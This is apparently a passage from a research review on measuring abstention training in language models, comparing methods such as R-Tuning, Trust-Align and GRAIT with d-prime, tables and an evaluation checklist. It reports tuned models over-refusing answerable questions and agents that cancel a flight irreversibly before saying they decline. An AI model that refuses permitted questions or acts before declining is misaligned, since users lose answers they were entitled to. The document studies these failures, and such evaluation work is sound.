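The before-training row also shows what changing the threshold alone could have achieved. With $d'$ fixed at 1.12, a model that abstained on 80% of the unanswerable questions would abstain on about 39% of the answerable ones. Model A abstained on only 20% of the answerable questions, so its training improved discrimination. Model B did worse than the threshold change, abstaining on 70%. This comparison is the most direct test of whether training made abstention more accurate or only more frequent.

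### How far to trust d-prime

The formula fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the theory to safety refusals, handles this with a log-linear correction, adding 0.5 to each count of abstentions and 1 to each total number of questions. Even with the correction, a $d'$ based on very few abstentions is unreliable.

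The formula also assumes that the evidence varies equally within the two groups. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version that allows unequal variation but requires more than one threshold per model. It also recommends plotting the two abstention rates against each other as the threshold moves and measuring the area under the curve, because this requires no assumption about how the evidence is distributed.

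*Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether $d'$ stays constant when only the threshold should move. Models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt stated that 20% or 80% of them were. Across 72 comparisons, changing the stated share shifted the criterion by 1.19 on average and changed $d'$ by 0.14 on average, the latter in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where no model gave nearly the same answer to every text, $d'$ changed by 0.10. Changes in $d'$ of about 0.1 are therefore weak evidence that a model's discrimination has changed, at least on that task.

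### Trust-Align on questions about Minecraft

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses nearly all of these controls. Its benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft, all generated by the same procedure. Before a model answers, a search system gives it five passages from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The unanswerable questions concern features documented after that date. One is how many armor points copper horse armor provides, when the passages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. The prompt lets models use their own knowledge as well as the passages.

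Trust-Align uses preference optimisation to teach a model to answer only from supplied documents and otherwise abstain. Thakur and colleagues compared two Trust-Align models with the Qwen2.5 models they were tuned from. Correct abstention on the unanswerable questions rose from 35.7% to 89.3% for the smaller model and from 57.0% to 89.7% for the larger one, but the tuned models attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable questions.

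The original models' attempt rates appear only in a plot, but they can be calculated by dividing accuracy over all answerable questions by accuracy over those attempted. For Qwen2.5-3B, these accuracies were 49.1% and 50.3%, so it attempted about 97.6% of answerable questions. The same calculation gives 95.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. For the Trust-Align models, it gives 43.5% and 42.7%, which match the published rates almost exactly.

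| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Difference in points | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | 2.4% | 33.3 | 1.61 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 32.9 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | 4.3% | 52.7 | 1.89 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 32.4 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | 51.6 | 1.40 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 60.8 | 1.78 |

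Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and answering without improving it. For Trust-Align, the $d'$ values suggest that fine-tuning made the models worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions and 56% of the answerable ones. Lowering the threshold of Qwen2.5-3B to reach the same 89.3% should have made it abstain on only about 36% of the answerable ones. For the 7B model, the expected rate was about 26% and the actual rate was 57%. $d'$ fell by about 0.5 for the 3B model and 0.8 for the 7B model, which is three to five times the standard error of about 0.16 given the number of questions.

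The case for better abstention is stronger for the 7B model than for the 3B model. The difference between the 3B model's two rates hardly changed, and both of its results could lie on one trade-off curve if the evidence varied a third more among unanswerable questions than among answerable ones. For the 7B model's results to lie on one curve, the evidence would have to vary about 75% more.

Abstain-R1, by contrast, seems to have become better at discriminating between answerable and unanswerable questions. Compared with its original model under the same prompt, it declined 12 points more of the unanswerable questions and only 3 points more of the answerable ones, and $d'$ rose from 1.40 to 1.78. Thakur and colleagues don't count this as a real gain because their trade-off frontier consists of the best results from 27 other models, some far larger. A small model can improve on its starting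 point and still only reach that frontier.

The frontier is also of little use for judging Trust-Align. No other model attempted fewer than 78.7% of the answerable questions, so the Trust-Align models had no comparison at their own attempt rates.

Part of the problem may be that Trust-Align was trained to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, while this test also accepts answers from memory. But the search system returned the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions. At most 63 questions lacked that passage, while Trust-Align 3B declined 395.

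Abstaining on an answerable question isn't always over-refusal, since the model may not know the answer. Qwen2.5-3B scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that its Trust-Align version declined, compared with 49.1% on all answerable questions. These scores imply that the tuned model declined about 50% of the questions the original got right and 63% of those it got wrong. For the 7B model, the shares are about 52% and 65%. All four are approximate because the scores include half marks for partly correct answers. Both tuned models therefore kept some ability to pick out questions the originals got wrong, but they lost about half of the originals' correct answers.

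### Differences in the questions and the prompt

If the answerable and unanswerable halves of a test differ in style, a model can score well by recognising the style. Thakur and colleagues removed questions containing words such as "new" and "recently", then trained a simple classifier to tell the halves apart. With the names of game items removed, the classifier's AUROC was 0.57, close to chance.

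A common way to make unanswerable questions leaves clues that mark them as unanswerable. For their maths and science sets, Kirichenko and colleagues copied answerable questions and deleted everything before the final question. This keeps the subject the same but makes every unanswerable question shorter than its partner, so a tuned model might learn to abstain on short questions that begin abruptly. Changing one detail in the middle of a question would leave fewer clues.

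Some supposedly unanswerable questions may also have answers that a model can work out. Thakur and colleagues asked the models the 300 unanswerable questions without any passages. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ends before any of the new wiki pages appeared, still earned 19.8% of the available marks. Thakur and colleagues think the model guessed correctly from how older items work. An evaluator who skipped this check might mistake such guesses for leaked knowledge, or leaked knowledge for guesses.

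Comparisons of a model before and after training have to use the same prompt. Abstain-R1 uses its own prompt, which alone raised the original Qwen2.5-3B's correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%. That accounts for 40 of the 52 points between the original model with the standard prompt and Abstain-R1. Thakur and colleagues also tried a prompt, taken from another benchmark, that tells models to answer only from the passage. With it, nine model configurations declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones.

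### Judges that miss hedged answers

Evaluators usually have another language model decide whether a reply counts as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Their definition of abstention includes hedged replies, many of which a search for fixed phrases such as "I don't know" would miss.

An untrained model may express doubt in many ways, while abstention training teaches it a few stock phrases. If the judge recognizes the stock phrases but misses the other hedges, measured abstention rises even when the model expresses doubt no more often, and training looks more effective than it was. To detect this, people need to label a sample of replies from both versions of the model, on both kinds of question.

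The rule for what counts as abstention can change the ranking of models. When asked about a new Minecraft item, some models assert that it doesn't exist, which they have no way of knowing. Thakur and colleagues don't count these denials as abstention. Under their rule, Command A abstained correctly on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. If the denials count, the figures are 72.0% for Command A and 73.9% for the Qwen3.5 models.

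An abstention can also come too late or contradict the rest of the reply. Liu and colleagues found that some agents carried out an irreversible action and then said they were declining the task. For example, an agent could cancel a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The researchers therefore check the record of the agent's actions as well as its final message.

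### Known and unknown labels from another model

Known and unknown labels in a test, like those in training, should come from the model being tested, before tuning and under the same prompt. Labels from a stronger model penalize the tested model for abstaining on questions it can't answer, while labels from a weaker model reward it for abstaining on questions it can.

Suppose 11% of the questions in each group of the invented test belonged in the other group, and these errors were unrelated to the model's behaviour. That 11% is the smallest possible disagreement between Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. Model A's measured abstention rates would then be about 73% and 27% instead of 80% and 20%, and its $d'$ would fall from 1.68 to 1.25, so real progress would look smaller than it was.

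### Changes in the reason for refusing

A model can also refuse an unanswerable question for the wrong reason. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models images along with questions that the images could not answer. They sorted the replies into attempted answers, refusals that cite missing evidence, safety refusals and refusals without a clear reason. They also marked replies that contained both a refusal and an attempted answer.

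An instruction to refuse harmful requests raised the total refusal rate of the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, by 10 to 13 points, even though none of the questions was harmful. An evaluator who counted all refusals together would have mistaken this for better abstention. Supervised and preference-based training raised refusal more than the instructions did, but the trained models sometimes refused and answered in the same reply.

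When Suresh and colleagues moved the harmful-requests instruction from before the question to after it, the total refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed by less than 1 point, but 14.8% of the questions switched between an answer and a refusal. The total can therefore stay stable while many responses change in both directions. To check for a general rise in refusal, they asked the models to describe images. This is a weaker control than answerable questions about the same images, because a model could describe every image and still refuse most questions.

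### Checklist for an out-of-domain test

- Test answerable and unanswerable questions, or known and unknown ones, that come from the same source and differ as little as possible in wording.
- Report the abstention rate on each group before and after training, with the same prompt and the number of questions.
- Compare the tuned model with a random abstainer, with a model that always abstains, and with the untrained model at a stricter threshold.
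- Report $d'$ or the area under the curve as well as the difference in rates, and treat small changes in $d'$ as noise.
- Label known and unknown questions with the same model before tuning.
- Train a simple classifier on the wording to see whether style separates the two groups.
- Check the judge against human labels for both versions of the model, including hedged and mixed replies.
- Record the reason for each refusal, and count how many individual questions changed from an answer to an abstention and back.

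## Testing on new subject areas, question sets and prompts

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" because their models' confidence still helped separate correct from wrong answers on subjects and a dataset they had not trained on. All of these questions had answers, though the model might not know them. Their evidence is mostly average precision, which doesn't measure how many questions a model declines. Later tests of the same kind of training do report this, and the tuned models often declined a large share of the questions they could have answered.

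### Held-out domains in ParaRel and MMLU

Zhang and colleagues split the questions in the first 15 domains of ParaRel equally between training and the in-domain test, and used the other 16 domains for the out-of-domain test. They split the 57 subjects of MMLU in much the same way. The out-of-domain test is larger than the training set in both cases, with 13,974 questions against 5,575 for ParaRel and 9,155 against 2,448 for MMLU.

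The table gives average precision on the held-out domains, in percent.

| Held-out test and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.42 | 69.41 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 78.08 | 74.61 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 64.12 | 77.30 |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 26.08 | 24.75 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 66.38 | 68.69 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 67.38 | 77.41 |

R-Tuning led in four of the six comparisons, by as much as 13 points for LLaMA-13B on ParaRel. Much of that 13-point lead comes from a weak baseline. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 13B model scored 14 points below the 7B model, although it answered almost as many questions correctly (41.8% against 43.4%). With R-Tuning, the 13B model scored 77.30, slightly below the 7B model's 78.08 without abstention training.

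High average precision on a held-out domain can indicate that the model is usually more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but it doesn't measure how well a confidence threshold chosen on familiar questions works on new ones.

Results for R-Tuning-U, the variant that labels questions by entropy, suggest that a fixed confidence threshold would let more errors through on ParaRel's held-out questions than on its in-domain ones. The 13B model's accuracy fell from 70.5% in-domain to 48.4% on the held-out questions, but its average confidence fell only from 77.2% to 61.3%. Its expected calibration error roughly doubled, from 0.064 to 0.124. On MMLU, calibration error stayed level or fell.

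Most of the fall in confidence on ParaRel seems to come from the probability of the answer itself, which a model has without abstention training. Abstention training adds the probability of "sure", which averaged 59.6% on the in-domain questions and 61.2% on the held-out ones. For the 7B model, it averaged 50.0% and 49.5%, although accuracy fell by 22 points. The probability of "sure" tracked accuracy better on MMLU, where the held-out subjects were easier for the 13B model. That model's accuracy rose from 41.9% to 51.7%, and its probability of "sure" rose from 44.7% to 64.1%.

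### What the replacement models declined

Zhang and colleagues give answer rates for the replacement models, which abstain outright instead of rating their answers. As with the in-domain results, we can use the published figures to calculate how often each model abstained on questions it got wrong before tuning and on those it got right. Each cell shows the in-domain rate, then the held-out rate.

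| Test and model | Abstained where untrained model was wrong | Abstained where untrained model was right |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 80% → 69% | 12% → 37% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 80% → 84% | 16% → 49% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 84% → 86% | 17% → 40% |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 94% → 98% | 95% → 97% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 92% → 89% | 85% → 82% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 68% → 65% | 43% → 37% |

On ParaRel, the two larger models abstained on unknown questions at least as often in the new domains as in the old ones, but over-refusal more than doubled for all three models. The abstention rate on unknown questions therefore overstates how well abstention carried over. For the 13B model, $d'$ fell from about 1.95 to 1.33, so the model could still tell known from unknown questions in the new domains, but less well. The models may have learned how reliable they were on each type of fact in the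 training set, which would not help them with a new type.

On MMLU, the 13B model separated known from unknown questions about as well in held-out subjects as in familiar ones, though not very well in either. The two smaller models declined most questions in both.

Zhang and colleagues judge their compromise method, which lets the model learn either the reference answer or the abstention, worse than replacement out of domain. On the held-out ParaRel questions, the compromise 13B model was right on 60.4% of the questions it answered, against 76.1% for the replacement model. But it answered 56% of the questions instead of 30%, so it got 34% of all the questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 23% and 7% for replacement. The compromise method scores slightly higher for all three model sizes on truthful helpfulness, which weighs correct answers against wrong ones.

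### HaluEval after training on five datasets

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on a mix of ParaRel, MMLU, WiCE, HotpotQA and FEVER and tested them on 10,000 questions from HaluEval, which was not in the training mix. R-Tuning scored 73.85, 77.17 and 80.36 for the three models, from smallest to largest, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 72.11, 76.22 and 75.73. R-Tuning scored higher on all three, though by less than 2 points for the two smaller models.

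HaluEval resembles parts of the training mix because it supplies a passage of relevant facts with each question, and HotpotQA, WiCE and FEVER also supply text. The test therefore measures confidence in reading a supplied passage more than confidence in remembered facts. The paper's sample questions from HaluEval and HotpotQA are both comparisons, one about which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles and the other about which of two magazines started first.

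Zhang and colleagues also argue that refusal improves as a model trains on more tasks. The HaluEval scores don't test this, because there is no model trained on a single dataset to compare with.

### CRaFT, GRAIT and GeoDe on new question sets

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues tested their own method, GRAIT, together with R-Tuning and CRaFT on two unseen datasets. They trained on MMLU and tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that, like MMLU's, are multiple-choice. They also trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Each cell gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, the last calculated from the other two.

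| Model and test set | Untrained, prompt allowing "I don't know" | R-Tuning | CRaFT | GRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 44.4 / 35.7 / 19.9 | 55.8 / 38.1 / 6.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 / 9.4 | 55.2 / 26.5 / 18.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 65.3 / 14.4 / 20.3 | 79.4 / 16.2 / 4.4 | 74.1 / 12.7 / 13.2 | 70.2 / 8.7 / 21.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 19.8 / 34.8 / 45.4 | 22.6 / 60.9 / 16.5 | 26.7 / 62.0 / 11.3 | 20.8 / 49.7 / 29.5 |
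| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 | 25.1 / 74.9 / 0.0 | 27.0 / 57.6 / 15.4 | 21.9 / 38.8 / 39.3 |

GRAIT's abstention carried over well between the two multiple-choice sets. Without any prompt to abstain, Llama 2 had answered 53.9% of ARC-Challenge correctly and 46.0% wrongly. GRAIT cut the wrong answers to 26.5% and left the correct answers about the same. Llama 3 started at 80.6% correct and 19.5% wrong, and GRAIT removed more than half of its wrong answers but also about an eighth of its correct ones.

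On Natural Questions, a one-line instruction worked better than any of the fine-tuning methods. With the instruction, Llama 2 gave 15 points fewer wrong answers than with GRAIT, and one point fewer correct answers. The prompted model had a truthful helpfulness score of 5.6, while the tuned models scored between about −2 and 1.5, roughly what a model would get by abstaining at random. Over-refusal doesn't explain all of the lost correct answers, because ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, with no abstention targets, cut Llama 2's correct answers on Natural Questions from 28.9% to 23.2%.

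The Llama 3 figures for Natural Questions need more caution. After ordinary fine-tuning, correct and wrong answers add up to only 69.5%, although the training data did not teach the model to abstain. In another row, they add up to more than 100%. The prompt also has the best truthful helpfulness score on this dataset.

GeoDe, which drops ambiguous training questions, has better but also mixed results. An and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA, and they report separate F1 scores for answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 with a prompt allowing "I don't know" scored 61.4 for answering and 56.3 for abstaining. R-Tuning changed these to 47.0 and 78.1, but the combined reliability score stayed at 58.7, so by that measure its loss on known questions cancelled its gain on unknown ones. GeoDe scored 54.0 and 78.4, recovering about half of the loss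 in answering without weakening abstention.

On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, Llama 3's answering score was 69.9 with R-Tuning and 81.9 with GeoDe, while its abstaining score stayed at about 58. With Qwen3-8B, GeoDe lowered the answering score from 86.5 to 81.8 and raised the abstaining score from 45.1 to 47.2, so that model mostly became more cautious.

On SimpleQA, R-Tuning gave Llama 3 an abstention score of 96.1, but a model that knew 6% of the answers and declined every question would score about 97.

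### Training on Natural Questions and testing elsewhere

Gao and colleagues conclude that R-Tuning and other methods that fix labels before training generalise poorly. They trained models with each method on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, then tested them on TriviaQA, the biomedical questions of BioASQ, and ARC-Challenge. The table has the same format as before, and the untrained models again had a prompt that allowed them to abstain.

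| Model and test set | Untrained, with prompt | R-Tuning | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 / 1.3 | 55.4 / 8.7 / 35.9 | 67.9 / 8.6 / 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 6.5 / 65.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 | 10.3 / 1.9 / 87.8 | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 49.7 / 33.3 / 17.0 | 35.4 / 4.5 / 60.1 | 51.7 / 17.4 / 30.9 |
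| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | 43.2 / 35.0 / 21.8 | 22.7 / 2.1 / 75.2 | 43.0 / 21.8 / 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 88.0 / 11.1 / 0.9 | 52.6 / 2.4 / 45.0 | 87.2 / 10.5 / 2.3 |

R-Tuning reduced wrong answers in all six tests, so abstention clearly carried over, but it also removed many correct answers. On BioASQ, Llama 3.1 lost 85% of its wrong answers and half of its correct ones. It still chose which questions to decline with some skill, since 81% of the answers it gave were right, up from 56% before tuning.

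Llama 3.1 lost that skill on ARC-Challenge. Before R-Tuning it answered 82% of these questions correctly, more than on any of the other sets, but afterward it declined 88% of them. It declined almost at random, losing 87% of its correct answers and 89% of its wrong ones. Qwen2.5 remained somewhat selective on the same questions, losing 40% of its correct answers and 78% of its wrong ones.

The change of format probably explains much of this. When Zhu, Jiang and colleagues applied R-Tuning to the closely related Llama 3 8B and trained it on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the model declined only 4% of ARC-Challenge questions. The two studies also differ in their prompts and training settings, so the comparison is loose, but these differences are unlikely to account for a gap between 4% and 88% on the same dataset. Reports that R-Tuning transfers to ARC, or fails on it, should therefore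 specify what the model was trained on.

KARL, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method, avoided most of the over-refusal with the same training questions. On BioASQ, Llama 3.1's wrong answers fell by 34 points and its correct answers rose by 2, to 57.7%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised them to 66.0%, so some of KARL's score reflects better answering in general, and KARL still loses some correct answers by abstaining. The gains for Qwen2.5 were smaller.

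RLKF, the preference-training method, instead cut Qwen2.5's abstentions on TriviaQA from 17.0% to 1.7% and raised its wrong answers from 33.3% to 56.6%. Training a model to abstain can evidently make it abstain too little on a new question set, as well as too much.

Gao and colleagues also tested the reinforcement-learning methods on reasoning tasks, where abstention wasn't the aim. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, KARL raised Llama 3.1's abstention rate from 2.1% to 11.3% and lowered its share of correct answers from 64.3% to 62.5%. With a simpler reward that didn't depend on what the model could answer, abstention rose to 28.1% and the share of correct answers fell to 53.4%.

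### Removing the instruction to abstain

Prompts, as well as questions, can differ between training and use. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small open-weight models, MiMo-7B-RL and Qwen3-4B, partly on TriviaQA and partly on maths problems, a quarter of which had no answer. For short questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Refusing therefore gives a higher expected reward only when the model has less than a 10% chance of being right.

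MiMo and Qwen3-4B both became more cautious on SimpleQA, which was not in the training data. When training also rewarded a summary of the model's reasoning, MiMo's wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 14.2%, while its correct answers stayed at about 2%. Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%.

In a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues, half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They conclude that the ability to refuse depends on the instruction, and they advise developers to include it in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation.

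Wang and colleagues do not identify the model or the test questions in this experiment, and they give no results for answerable questions. They say only that they "fine-tuned" the model, probably with reinforcement learning, as in the rest of the paper.

That matters for how far the result extends. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from responses it produces itself, so if it never declined a question without the instruction during training, there was no refusal to reward. Gao and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they started training with a reward that gave nothing for abstaining. The model stopped abstaining entirely, so a later stage that rewarded abstention had no effect.

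In refusal-aware instruction tuning, the developer writes "I don't know" into the training targets, so the model doesn't have to come up with it first. The fall to zero is therefore weak evidence about R-Tuning or GeoDe, though both may still depend on the prompt to a lesser degree. If every training prompt contains the same instruction, the model gets no practice in abstaining without it. An and colleagues train GeoDe with an instruction before each question, and R-Tuning's padded models give their confidence in response to a fixed question that the software adds. To measure this dependence, a developer would have to test the same known and unknown questions with and without the instruction.

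Such a dependence would be a small problem for a company that writes its own system prompt, but a larger one for people who download an open-weight model and prompt it as they like.

### Adding documents and asking for longer answers

A prompt can also change because a developer adds retrieved documents. GeoDe trains on questions without documents, but it also reduced wrong answers when the question came with a passage containing the answer. The same happened when An and colleagues mixed in related passages that don't contain the answer. In that test, the untrained model got 63.8% right and 36.2% wrong. The version of GeoDe that reads the end of the model's answer got 53.4% right and 13.0% wrong, while R-Tuning got 50.4% and 15.3%. Abstention learned on remembered facts therefore carried over to answering from supplied passages, though GeoDe's share of correct answers was about 10 points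 lower than the untrained model's.

Wang and colleagues report a similar effect for long answers. After training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the prompts in FactScore, a test of the factual claims in longer responses, and MiMo about 20%. They attribute this to caution learned on short questions, but their training also included long answers, rewarded only if every claim was correct, which may explain some of the caution. Their main score rose from 5.0% to about 44% for Qwen3-4B, but it counts refusals as correct, so it overstates the improvement in the answers themselves.

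### Abstention on unknown and known questions, study by study

The table shows the change in abstention, in percentage points, on questions the model got wrong before training (unknown) and on those it got right (known). Cells are blank where the main results don't separate the two groups. The last column gives correct and wrong answers as percentages of all questions, before and after training. The R-Tuning figures from Zhang and colleagues are for replacement targets, except on HaluEval. The "before" figures from Gao and colleagues are for a prompt that allowed abstention.

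| Study, method and model | Training set | Test set | Change on unknown | Change on known | Correct / wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B | ParaRel, 15 domains | ParaRel, 16 other domains | +86 | +40 | 34.5 / 65.5 → 23.0 / 7.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B | MMLU, half of the subjects | MMLU, other subjects | +65 | +37 | 47.6 / 52.4 → 32.5 / 15.8 |
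| Zhang and colleagues, R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B | Five mixed datasets | HaluEval | | | |
| Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, CRaFT, Llama 3 8B | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | | | 80.6 / 19.5 → 74.1 / 12.7 |
| Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, GRAIT, Llama 3 8B | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | | | 80.6 / 19.5 → 70.2 / 8.7 |
| Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, GRAIT, Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | | | 28.9 / 71.1 → 20.8 / 49.7 |
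| An and colleagues, GeoDe, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions, SciQ, SimpleQA | | | |
| Gao and colleagues, R-Tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | BioASQ | | | 55.8 / 43.9 → 27.9 / 6.5 |
| Gao and colleagues, R-Tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | ARC-Challenge | | | 81.7 / 18.0 → 10.3 / 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, KARL, Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | BioASQ | | | 55.8 / 43.9 → 57.7 / 9.5 |
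| Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA, maths and long answers | SimpleQA | | | 2.7 / 70.6 → 1.8 / 13.0 |

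## Testing on kinds of unanswerable question absent from training

The held-out questions in ParaRel, BioASQ and ARC-Challenge all have answers, so a model that abstains on the right ones shows only that it can judge its own knowledge in a new subject or format. Some questions have no answer, such as "List the reason why mice can catch cats" from the FalseQA set. A harder test of transfer is whether training a model to abstain on facts it doesn't know also teaches it to decline questions like this, or whether training on questions like this teaches it to abstain on unknown facts. Researchers have run such tests less often, and several of these tests left out the answerable questions needed to interpret the results.

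### R-Tuning on false premises, invented concepts and unknowable questions

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 2,365 questions from FalseQA, 2,078 from NEC and the 1,032 unanswerable questions in SelfAware. A typical NEC question asks how long a "Leogoteo" lives in the wild, though no such animal exists. The table gives the refusal rates as ranges across the three model sizes. The prompt for the untrained and ordinarily fine-tuned models allowed them to refuse.

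| Test set | R-Tuning, padding | R-Tuning, replacement | Ordinary fine-tuning | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA (false premises) | 87.3% to 96.6% | 97.7% to 99.1% | 2.1% to 18.4% | 8.9% to 24.1% |
| NEC (invented concepts) | 95.7% to 99.2% | 99.5% to 99.9% | 1.0% to 20.6% | 2.0% to 7.3% |
| SelfAware (unanswerable part) | 91.0% to 96.6% | 98.6% to 99.7% | 5.2% to 34.8% | 17.0% to 28.0% |

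The paper is unclear about which variant produced the rates of 87% to 99%. The caption of its main table attributes them to the replacement variant, but a fuller table in the appendix lists them under padding and shows higher rates for replacement. A padded model always answers before stating whether it is sure, so its refusals here are presumably answers followed by "I am unsure". A user who asked about the Leogoteo might therefore get a made-up lifespan followed by that warning.

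Zhang and colleagues left out SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions, so these rates don't show whether refusals also rose on those.

Their other results suggest that the problem is serious for replacement, since the smallest replacement model declined nearly all of the answerable questions in MMLU's held-out subjects. A model like that could decline 99% of FalseQA without detecting any false premises. LLaMA-13B was more selective.

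The case for padding is somewhat better. LLaMA-13B with R-Tuning-U gave "sure" an average probability of about 61% on held-out ParaRel questions. If the main variant behaved similarly, it did not mark everything as unsure, and a rate of 96% on FalseQA would reflect some real difference between the questions, though it could be one of style. ParaRel questions ask for one attribute of a named person or thing, such as Georgi Parvanov's country of citizenship, while FalseQA includes instructions to list reasons for something absurd. A model could mark a question as "unsure" because it looks unlike its training questions.

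All three padded models handled questions about invented concepts better than questions with false premises. An and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B. These results fit the idea that abstention training makes models sensitive to unfamiliar names, which a false-premise question about cats and mice does not contain.

The results were less favorable in Becker and colleagues' experiment with invented nouns, where abstention rose almost as much on matched answerable questions as on the unanswerable ones.

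### From dated questions to reading passages and multiple choice

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models on a different kind of question and counted both correct and mistaken abstentions. They used TimeQA, in which each question concerns a particular period and comes with a long document that doesn't always contain the answer. For example, when asked who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, whom the dataset lists as her husband from 1968 to 1974. The easy version of TimeQA states times explicitly, and the hard version uses vaguer expressions such as "early 1980s".

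The training target is "No Answer" whenever the document lacks the answer, whatever the model knows. The labels are therefore the same for every model, so this is not refusal-aware instruction tuning in the strict sense. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on questions paired with their documents, making two passes through the data, and then tested the models on three sets unrelated to time.

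SQuAD v2 is the closest to the training task, since its questions are about a Wikipedia passage that may not contain the answer. The other two sets, MMLU and HellaSwag, are multiple-choice. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. For both sets, the researchers removed the correct option from 12% of the questions and a wrong option from the rest, leaving three options each time. The asker implies that one of the options is right, so the questions without a correct option resemble questions with a false premise more than questions whose passage lacks the answer.

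The table gives how many unanswerable questions each model declined, then how many answerable ones it declined. SQuAD had 1,531 unanswerable and 1,469 answerable questions. Each multiple-choice set had about 240 unanswerable questions, which implies about 1,760 answerable ones.

| Test set and model | Untrained | Supervised, TimeQA-Easy | Supervised, TimeQA-Hard | Reinforcement learning, TimeQA-Easy |
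|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 1.5B | 36 / 267 | 43 / 161 | 20 / 136 | 5 / 1 |
| HellaSwag, 7B | 7 / 44 | 33 / 134 | 8 / 51 | not tested |
| MMLU, 1.5B | 18 / 103 | 28 / 133 | 16 / 119 | 8 / 1 |
| MMLU, 7B | 17 / 60 | 42 / 92 | 18 / 31 | not tested |
| SQuAD, 1.5B | 1,266 / 1,047 | 1,052 / 665 | 889 / 578 | 11 / 4 |
| SQuAD, 7B | 193 / 19 | 1,062 / 330 | 1,031 / 359 | not tested |

The 7B model on SQuAD changed the most. Before training, it abstained on 13% of the unanswerable questions and 1% of the answerable ones. After training on TimeQA-Easy, it abstained on 69% and 22%. Most of this change was a general increase in abstention, since the model's $d'$ rose only from about 1.08 to 1.26, which is within two standard errors of no change. If the untrained model had lowered its threshold for abstaining until it declined 69% of the unanswerable questions, it would have declined about 28%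 of the answerable ones, slightly more than the 22% it declined after training.

After training on TimeQA-Easy, both models made more correct abstentions on the multiple-choice sets. Zhou, Jin and colleagues describe "consistent improvements" for both, but the 1.5B model's correct abstentions on SQuAD fell from 1,266 to 1,052. Before training, that model had also declined to answer 71% of the answerable questions. After training, that share fell to 45%, and $d'$ rose from 0.38 to 0.61. Counting only correct abstentions would hide this improvement and overstate the 7B model's.

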